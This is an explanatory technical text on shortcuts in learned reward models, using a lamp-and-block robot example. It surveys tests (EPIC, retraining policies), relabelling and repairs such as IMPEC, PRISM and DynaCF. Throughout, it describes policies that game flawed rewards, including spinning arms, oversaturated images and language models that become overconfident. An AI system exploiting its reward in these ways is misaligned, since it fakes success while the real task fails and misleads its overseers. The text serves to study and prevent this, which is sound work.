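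A good result doesn't prove that the original model used the lamp, and the new model may have found another cue that the engineers didn't mask. Chance differences between training runs can also look like an effect of the masking, so it is better to compare several runs with masking to several without. Michaud and colleagues recommend removing the score display from Atari games whenever researchers test a method for learning rewards, since a model that can read the display doesn't have to learn much about the game.

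### Compare the model with the true reward

When the true reward is available, a researcher can measure how far the learned one is from it. Subtracting one from the other won't do, for the reason seen in the gridworld with two goals: very different values can favour the same policies. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores such differences. It first adjusts each reward $R$ for a move from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$:

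$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb E\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $\gamma$ is again the discount, and the capital letters are states and actions drawn at random. The added terms cancel any potential shaping. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of moves:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The result is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposite ones.

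For a model that scores only the latest image, the adjustment just subtracts the average score, which doesn't affect the correlation. This makes EPIC easy to work out for the lamp example, taking one final image per rollout and a true reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure:

| Rollouts used for the comparison | Model uses lamp and block | Model uses block only |
|---|---|---|
| Original pool | 0.27 | 0.39 |
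| Each lamp in half of the successes and half of the failures | 0.56 | 0.39 |

Measured by EPIC distance on the original pool, the model with the shortcut is closer to the true reward. Only the balanced rollouts reveal the problem. EPIC therefore needs crossed data itself and doesn't replace a crossed test.

Gleave and colleagues demonstrated the same weakness with a reward designed to exploit it. This reward matched the true reward everywhere in a maze except near one spot, where it was higher than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on an expert's moves and 0.397 on a mixture of expert and random moves, which sometimes reached the spot. Policies trained on this reward averaged a true return of −30.4, compared with −5.19 for policies trained on the true reward.

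*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) points out that the method's adjustment pairs states at random, so a learned model may have to score a household robot teleporting across a room. Nothing like this appears in the model's training data, so the score may be arbitrary. The paper proposes an alternative that uses only moves that are roughly possible. The problem would affect a model that compares images from before and after a move, but not one that scores a single image at a time.

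Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits how much return an agent loses by following the best policy for the wrong reward, provided the test data cover the moves that the best policies make. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) argues that this guarantee is too narrow, and shows that EPIC provides none for policies that are only partly trained. Its own family of distances covers both cases, but requires knowledge of how the environment responds to actions.

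All these comparisons need a true reward, but engineers usually train reward models because they don't have one. For a success classifier, people can label the outcomes of a few hundred rollouts, and those labels can serve as the true reward. Gleave and colleagues also suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and trusting a large group that agrees. This is risky for detecting shortcuts, since models trained on the same pool of rollouts may agree because they all learned the same shortcut.

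### Train a policy and watch what it does

Any test on a fixed set of recordings can miss errors in situations that the recordings don't contain. Training a policy on the reward model's scores produces new situations, especially ones that the model scores too highly. To test for this, engineers keep the reward model fixed, train a policy from scratch and have people judge the resulting rollouts. High scores for rollouts that people judge to be failures are direct evidence of an error in the reward model.

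A test for shortcuts should include training a new policy from scratch on the learned reward. Gleave and colleagues did this with two rewards learned by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a relative of GAIL that also trains reward and policy together. In a simple maze task with numerical inputs, the policies trained alongside these rewards had returns of −5.43 and −5.05, about as good as those of policies trained on the true reward. New policies trained on the finished rewards scored only −27.3 and −30.7. The rewards were apparently reasonable for the moves the original policies made but wrong for the moves an untrained policy makes.

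The success rate alone can hide a fault. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment from *CriticHack* in which training against a fixed reward model raised the success rate but also the number of times the robot handled the wrong object. To find such faults, someone has to watch the failures and sort them by type.

This test requires the most resources, and its results can be ambiguous. A policy may fail because the reward was wrong or because reinforcement learning didn't find a good policy. It may also succeed with a wrong reward. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who ranks three states A, B, C from best to worst, and a reward model that ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least preferred state.

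Reliance on the lamp can go undetected in the same way, since a policy trained only under the new lamp may still learn to lift the block. The engineers would detect the fault only if they also scored some of the policy's rollouts under the old lamp.

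## What does a shortcut in the reward model do to the policy, and can it be repaired?

The harm that a shortcut does to the policy depends largely on whether the policy can change the cue. In the lamp example, the classifier's log-odds are a sum of one part $f$ that depends on the outcome $u$ and another part $g$ that depends on the cue $z$. If the log-odds serve as the reward, a policy $\pi$ earns on average

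$$J(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi[f(u)]+\mathbb E_\pi[g(z)]$$

If the policy cannot affect the lamp, the second term is the same for every policy, so only the outcome determines how policies rank. A policy that can reach the switch, however, can also earn reward through the second term.

### A cue the policy cannot change

Under the new lamp, the classifier scores a lifted block at 0.98 and a block still on the table at 0.61, if it reads the block correctly. Successes still score higher than failures, but by only 0.37. A classifier that used only the block would score them 0.85 and 0.15, a gap of 0.70.

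Whether the smaller gap matters depends on how engineers turn scores into rewards. While the lamp stays the same, each classifier has only two outputs, so one reward is a rescaled version of the other. A training algorithm that rescales rewards to a fixed spread over the policy's current rollouts would remove the difference. Using log-odds as the reward would also remove it, because both classifiers then have a gap of 3.47.

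Rescaling over the whole pool of labelled recordings works less well. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* describes this kind of rescaling and notes that deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the scale of the reward. In the lamp example, the pool contains both lamps, and the difference between them adds to the spread, so the gap between a late success and a late failure would be 0.86 standard deviations, compared with 2.0 for the block-only classifier. A threshold of 0.5 is even worse, because every rollout under the new lamp would count as a success and the policy would have nothing to learn from.

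A lamp that changes at random between rollouts adds noise to the reward. If each rollout is equally likely to have either lamp, a failure scores higher than a success a quarter of the time, when the failure has the new lamp and the success has the old one. Successes still score higher on average, so the policy can learn to lift the block, but it needs more rollouts.

The shortcut can do more damage if engineers also use the classifier to choose training data. If they trained a new policy to imitate only the rollouts that score above 0.5, they would discard every success under the old lamp and keep failures under the new one.

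### A cue the policy can change

Now suppose that the robot arm can reach the lamp's switch. Each attempt starts under the old lamp, with the block on the table.

| What the robot does | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.02 |
| Lifts the block | 0.39 |
| Turns on the new lamp | 0.61 |
| Does both | 0.98 |

Turning on the new lamp adds 4.39 to the log-odds, and lifting the block adds 3.47. A policy with time for only one of them gets more reward by turning on the lamp, even if it could lift the block every time.

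The best policy does both, so this shortcut wouldn't necessarily prevent the robot from learning the task. But pressing a switch is probably easier to learn than grasping a block, and a policy that learns by trial and error may find the switch first. Its average score would then rise from 0.02 to 0.61 without any successes. An engineer who looked only at the reward would think training was going well.

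A policy has some control over nearly all visual cues. A robot with a wrist camera can point the camera at a brighter part of the table, and Xu and Denil's simulated arm hid all the objects from the camera. A slow policy might also have more of its frames recorded in daylight, because it is still running after sunrise.

### A slight correlation and a spinning arm

The lamp is either old or new, so changing it can add at most 4.39. Some cues have no such limit, and a policy can push them far beyond anything in the training recordings. Tien and colleagues found a clear case, though their reward models received numerical measurements rather than pixels.

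They studied three simulated tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient and scratching an itch. For each one, they took a policy trained on the true reward and replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones. This gave 324 runs of varying quality. They used the true reward to label the better run in every possible pair, which gave 52,326 preferences. Then they trained a reward model on these preferences and a new policy on the reward model.

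| Task | Reward model's accuracy on unseen pairs | Success, policy trained on learned reward | Success, policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.966 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Scratching | 0.928 | 0.01 | 0.97 |

The learned reward was higher for the worse-performing policy on all three tasks, so the fault was in the reward model.

The reaching arm learned to fold up and spin. Its true reward depended only on distance to the target and motor effort, but in the training runs, faster rotation was weakly correlated with higher reward, and the reward model gave rotation speed a small positive weight. None of those runs showed an arm spinning as fast as it did under the new policy, so the preference data did not train the model to give such behaviour a low score.

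A small weight can matter this much, as we can see with some invented numbers. Suppose that distance has a weight of 1, speed has a weight of 0.1, and both vary by 2 units in the training runs. Distance can change the score by 2 and speed by only 0.2, so speed hardly affects accuracy on unseen pairs. If a new policy increases speed by 50 units, it gains 5, more than it could gain from distance.

Tien and colleagues then removed irrelevant measurements, such as joint angles and speeds, from the reward model's input. The reaching policy improved greatly, and the more irrelevant measurements they left in, the worse it did. Feeding did not improve in the same way. The reward model's main error there involved the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which stayed in the input because it matters for the task. Scratching still failed, but it improved a lot when they added a ready-made signal for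 whether the robot had scratched the itch.

A visual reward model takes images as input, so engineers can't remove a cue such as speed by deleting its column from the data. They can mask a cue that stays in one part of the image, such as a game's score display, but masking doesn't work for a lamp that lights the whole scene or a robot arm that covers the block as it moves.

Two other repairs, a larger reward network and a penalty on unfamiliar behaviour, failed. In one comparison, the larger network was closer than the smaller one to the true reward on the training runs (an EPIC distance of 0.210 versus 0.233), but further from it on the behaviour that policies produced during reinforcement learning (0.707 versus 0.598). The penalty used a fixed discriminator to measure how far the policy's behaviour differed from the training runs. Performance got worse, and the policy seems to have learned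 to exploit the discriminator as well.

More data did help on a simulated running robot. The learned reward was higher for the worse policy when trained on 780 preferences, but higher for the better policy when trained on 52,326. The true reward for this robot depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the model received as a single number, whereas a camera image contains no such number for most robot tasks.

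### Oversaturated colours

Colour is a cue that an image generator controls completely. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* trained a generator called Janus-Pro with several existing reward models. One of them, HPS, is a version of CLIP trained to predict which images people prefer. Training on HPS produced vivid backgrounds and striking colours, and often unrealistic, oversaturated pictures. The generator also got worse at putting the right objects in the right places.

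The side effects depended on the reward. Training with an object detector, which rewards images for containing the requested objects, produced simple scenes centred on those objects. Combining the detector with HPS still produced oversaturated images.

The policy appears to be exploiting a colour cue, but HPS and the other existing reward models were not trained on images from Janus-Pro, the generator they were scoring, so they could not have learned to prefer saturated images by comparing its early and late output. The researchers also inferred the preference for colour from the generated pictures, whereas a more direct test would change only the saturation of an image and score it again. Training on HPS did bring some improvement, raising the generator's overall score on a benchmark from 0.28 to 0.36 and its realism score from 0.36 to 0.45.

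With every reward the researchers tried, the generators also produced structural artefacts such as duplicated limbs and distorted tennis rackets. To test whether the reward models penalised these, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images, with one image in each pair free of artefacts. They gave a reward model one point for scoring the clean image higher and half a point for a tie.

| Reward model | Clean image higher | Tie | Clean image lower | Accuracy |
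|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| HPS (human preference) | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ImageReward (human preference) | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward (the researchers' own) | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

In the table, the object detector usually gave both images the same score, so it seldom penalised or favoured artefacts. MANIQA and Aesthetic Score gave the flawed image a higher score more often than not, so artefacts may come with something these models reward.

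ArtifactReward uses a vision-language model to judge whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. The researchers refined the model's prompt using about 200 labelled examples. Adding this reward to HPS during training raised realism from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. If some of the earlier aesthetic score came from oversaturated colours, losing that part may not matter much.

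### Labelling what the policy does now

When a policy exploits a cue, it produces the recordings that the reward model's training data lacked. Suppose that the robot has learned to turn on the new lamp and leave the block on the table. Engineers record 1,000 of these rollouts, and people label them all as failures. The original pool contained 900 successes and 100 failures under the new lamp. With the new rollouts, it contains 900 successes and 1,100 failures, so the new lamp is no longer a sign of success. If the classifier retrains on the larger pool and still reads the block correctly 85% of the time, its best scores change as follows:

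| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Block on the table, old lamp | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Block lifted, old lamp | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Block on the table, new lamp | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Block lifted, new lamp | 0.98 | 0.82 |

Turning on the lamp now adds 2.00 in log-odds, while lifting the block still adds 3.47. The shortcut remains because the old lamp still appears mostly with failures, but the robot now gets more reward for lifting the block than for turning on the lamp. About 150 of the new rollouts would have been enough to reverse the order.

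New labels don't have this effect if the policy can't change the lamp. Another 1,000 rollouts from the late policy, all under the new lamp, would add 900 successes and 100 failures, so the ratio under that lamp would still be nine to one and the lamp would still be worth 4.39. To repair this shortcut, engineers have to break the correlation between the lamp and success, for example by running the early policy under the new lamp.

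The Pong agents that played endless volleys are an early example of what happens without new labels. Even when labelling continued, Christiano and colleagues asked for labels less often as training went on, with the rate falling by about half each time the number of steps doubled. This schedule saves work, but a loophole that the policy finds late in training gets fewer labels.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* provides stronger evidence, from its tests of frozen reward models in nine games. New agents trained on a frozen model did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained while the model was still changing, even though a finished model might seem easier to learn from. The new agents exploited the frozen model in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The researchers found persistent exploitation only with frozen models. When labelling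 continued, the true score sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, which is consistent with the agent finding a loophole before new labels closed it.

How long a loophole lasts depends partly on which clips people see. In that study, the clips were a random sample of the agent's play. If 1% of clips show the exploit and people compare 100 pairs, there is a 13% chance that none of the 200 clips shows it.

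The labels also have to be right. In Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, agents trained on human labels did clearly worse than agents trained on labels computed from the game's score, partly because people tried to encourage promising behaviour instead of judging only the result. They preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, and the resulting rewards left agents stuck repeating useless behaviour. Someone labelling robot videos could make the same mistake by crediting an arm that seems about to succeed.

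Tien and colleagues found evidence that new labels may not be enough to repair a policy. They trained a reward model and a policy, sampled 10 runs from the policy, and compared these runs with each other and with the original ones. Then they trained both networks further and repeated the process 50 times. The reward model's test error stayed very low, but the policy still performed poorly.

They call this a preliminary exploration, and it doesn't identify the cause. Perhaps the extra training in each round was too short for the policy to unlearn its bad behavior, or perhaps the policy found a new loophole whenever the labels closed an old one. In the lamp example, the classifier can rely on only two things, so once one loophole is closed, the policy can earn reward only by doing the task. A reward model with dozens of inputs, or thousands of pixels, may have many more loopholes.

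### Choosing better comparisons from old recordings

Engineers sometimes have to work with existing recordings because new rollouts are too expensive or too dangerous. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) studied this situation in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, where they call a shortcut in a learned reward "reward confusion".

They built six small gridworld tasks with deliberate cues. In one, the agent must fetch a key. During training, most keys are yellow and most other objects are not, but during testing any object can be any colour. In two others, the goal is usually in a particular place during training.

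In the remaining three, the agent controls the cue. The agent carries a glass of water, which ripples while the agent moves and becomes calm when the agent stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, calm water is a sign of success. A reward model that learns to reward calm water will also reward the agent for stopping anywhere else.

The IMPEC method chooses which recordings people should compare. It keeps many possible reward functions and picks the recording whose rank would narrow them down the most. In the lamp example, a reward based on the lamp and a reward based on the block differ most on late failures and early successes, so IMPEC should pick those recordings first.

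A person then places the chosen recording in a ranked list by comparing it with a few others. Six answers are enough to place a new recording in a list of 63, and its position determines how it compares with all of them. But one wrong answer can put a recording far from its proper place and so produce many wrong labels. The researchers kept the level of error low in their experiments.

The table gives the average true return over five training runs, with the standard deviation.

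| Task | Cue | Ordinary preference learning | IMPEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal | calm water | 12.9 ± 8.2 | 18.1 ± 2.2 |
| Reach the goal, moving obstacles | calm water | 7.2 ± 6.6 | 11.8 ± 2.8 |
| Reach the goal, lava in the way | calm water | 8.7 ± 12.8 | 17.7 ± 2.0 |
| Reach the goal, lava, goal can move | position | 3.5 ± 1.3 | 7.2 ± 2.2 |
| Go to a door | position | 1.6 ± 0.3 | 1.7 ± 0.5 |
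| Fetch a key | colour | 10.6 ± 2.9 | 11.5 ± 1.2 |

The standard deviations are large because some training runs learned the cue and others learned the task. IMPEC's averages are higher mainly because fewer of its runs learned the cue. Chen and colleagues describe their statistical evidence as not particularly strong, and the gain on the colour task is small compared with the variation between runs.

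The method also needs some cases that break the correlation, which happens about 10% of the time in the training version of the tasks with colour and position cues. If every success in a set of recordings had the new lamp and every failure had the old one, no choice of comparisons could show whether the lamp or the success matters.

### Repairs developed for text

Recent work on language models has produced more ways to train a reward model not to rely on known cues. These reward models judge written answers, and their shortcuts include length, formatting and a flattering tone. The methods below have not been shown to work on images, but in principle they can be applied to the lamp example.

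PRISM, from Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, changes the Bradley-Terry loss to

$$L=-\operatorname{mean}\,\log\sigma\big(\Delta-\lambda_1K\big)+\lambda_2\sum_j\rho_j^2$$

$\Delta$ is the reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, and $\sigma$ turns a difference in reward into a probability. $K$ measures how similar the two answers are in the listed shortcut features. It is 1 if they match exactly and close to 0 if they are very different. $\rho_j$ is the correlation between the reward and shortcut feature $j$ within a batch of training examples, and each $\lambda$ sets the strength of one of the two changes.

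The first change gives more weight in training to pairs that the model can't rank using a shortcut. At the start of training, when $\Delta$ is zero, setting $\lambda_1$ to 1 gives a matching pair 46% more weight in the update than a very different pair. With rollouts, the extra weight would go to comparisons under the same lamp.

The second change could do harm because the lamp agrees with the outcome in 90% of the pooled early and late rollouts. Even a perfect reward would have a correlation of 0.8 with the lamp, so the penalty would push the model away from the correct reward. Engineers could avoid this by using batches in which each lamp appears equally often with success and failure, but they would need enough crossed cases to fill those batches.

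Ye and colleagues report that PRISM improved accuracy on preference data that differed from the training data and made the resulting policies less dependent on shortcuts. However, unlike Żołna and colleagues' constraining sets, PRISM requires someone to list the shortcuts in advance.

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tries to find which training examples encourage a shortcut. It edits the preferred answer in each pair to change its formatting, wordiness or tone while keeping its content. If the edit greatly changes the difference in reward, or reverses the model's preference, it gives the pair less weight in training, but never less than a tenth of the normal amount.

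This raised a smaller reward model's accuracy on the hardest part of the RM-Bench benchmark from 41.3% to 50.0%, and a larger one's from 49.8% to 54.4%. Guessing would get 50%, so style had pushed the smaller model's accuracy below chance, and the change only brought it back up to chance.

When the researchers measured each pair's sensitivity only once, before training, the smaller model's accuracy fell to 38.5%, below that of ordinary training, because the model hadn't yet learned the shortcuts that the measurement was meant to detect. The same problem would arise if engineers checked a reward model on early rollouts and then added later ones that showed a new lamp.

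The method might not help much with the lamp. Formatting matters more for some pairs of answers than for others, but a lamp appears in every image. Once the classifier in the example has learned to use the lamp, changing it in any successful rollout shifts the log-odds by the same 4.39, so every pair would get the same minimum weight. Liu and colleagues tested the method only on text, and they list reward models that handle images as future work.

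### Removing one cue can strengthen another

A repair can remove the shortcut it targets and still leave the policy no better. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model using a reward model that scores written answers, and subtracted a penalty for length from the scores. The answers became shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence, and the language model answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change.

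Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. According to the researchers, the policy could no longer increase its reward through length, so it did so through confidence instead. Part of the effect might be more direct, since a short answer has less room for caveats.

They also prove that no test on a fixed set of examples can reliably distinguish a successful repair from one that moves the policy to another cue or one that overcorrects and makes the policy worse. This holds even if the testers know the true reward of every example.

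Suppose engineers remove a lamp's influence from a robot arm's reward model, then test the model on recordings in which the arm withdraws if and only if it has lifted the block. One repaired model might base its score on whether the block was lifted, and another on whether the arm withdrew. Both would give every recording the same score, so no accuracy measure on these recordings could distinguish them. A policy trained on the second model could earn the full reward by withdrawing the arm without lifting the block.

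Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published repairs for learned preferences and found none that reported enough evidence to rule out this kind of substitution. They recommend testing a repair with at least two starting policies and measuring several other features as well as the one the repair was meant to remove. The tests can use full training or best-of-N selection, which produces several answers and keeps the one that scores highest.

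Best-of-N selection would be a useful first test of a repaired visual reward model because it doesn't require training a new policy. Engineers could record 64 rollouts, select the few with the highest scores, and compare them with the rest for lighting, arm position, duration and actual success. If the selected rollouts ended with a withdrawn arm more often but didn't succeed more often, the model would probably be rewarding the arm's withdrawal. The test can't reveal a cue that is absent from all 64 rollouts, such as an arm spinning faster than under any earlier policy, so it would still be worth training a new policy on the repaired reward.
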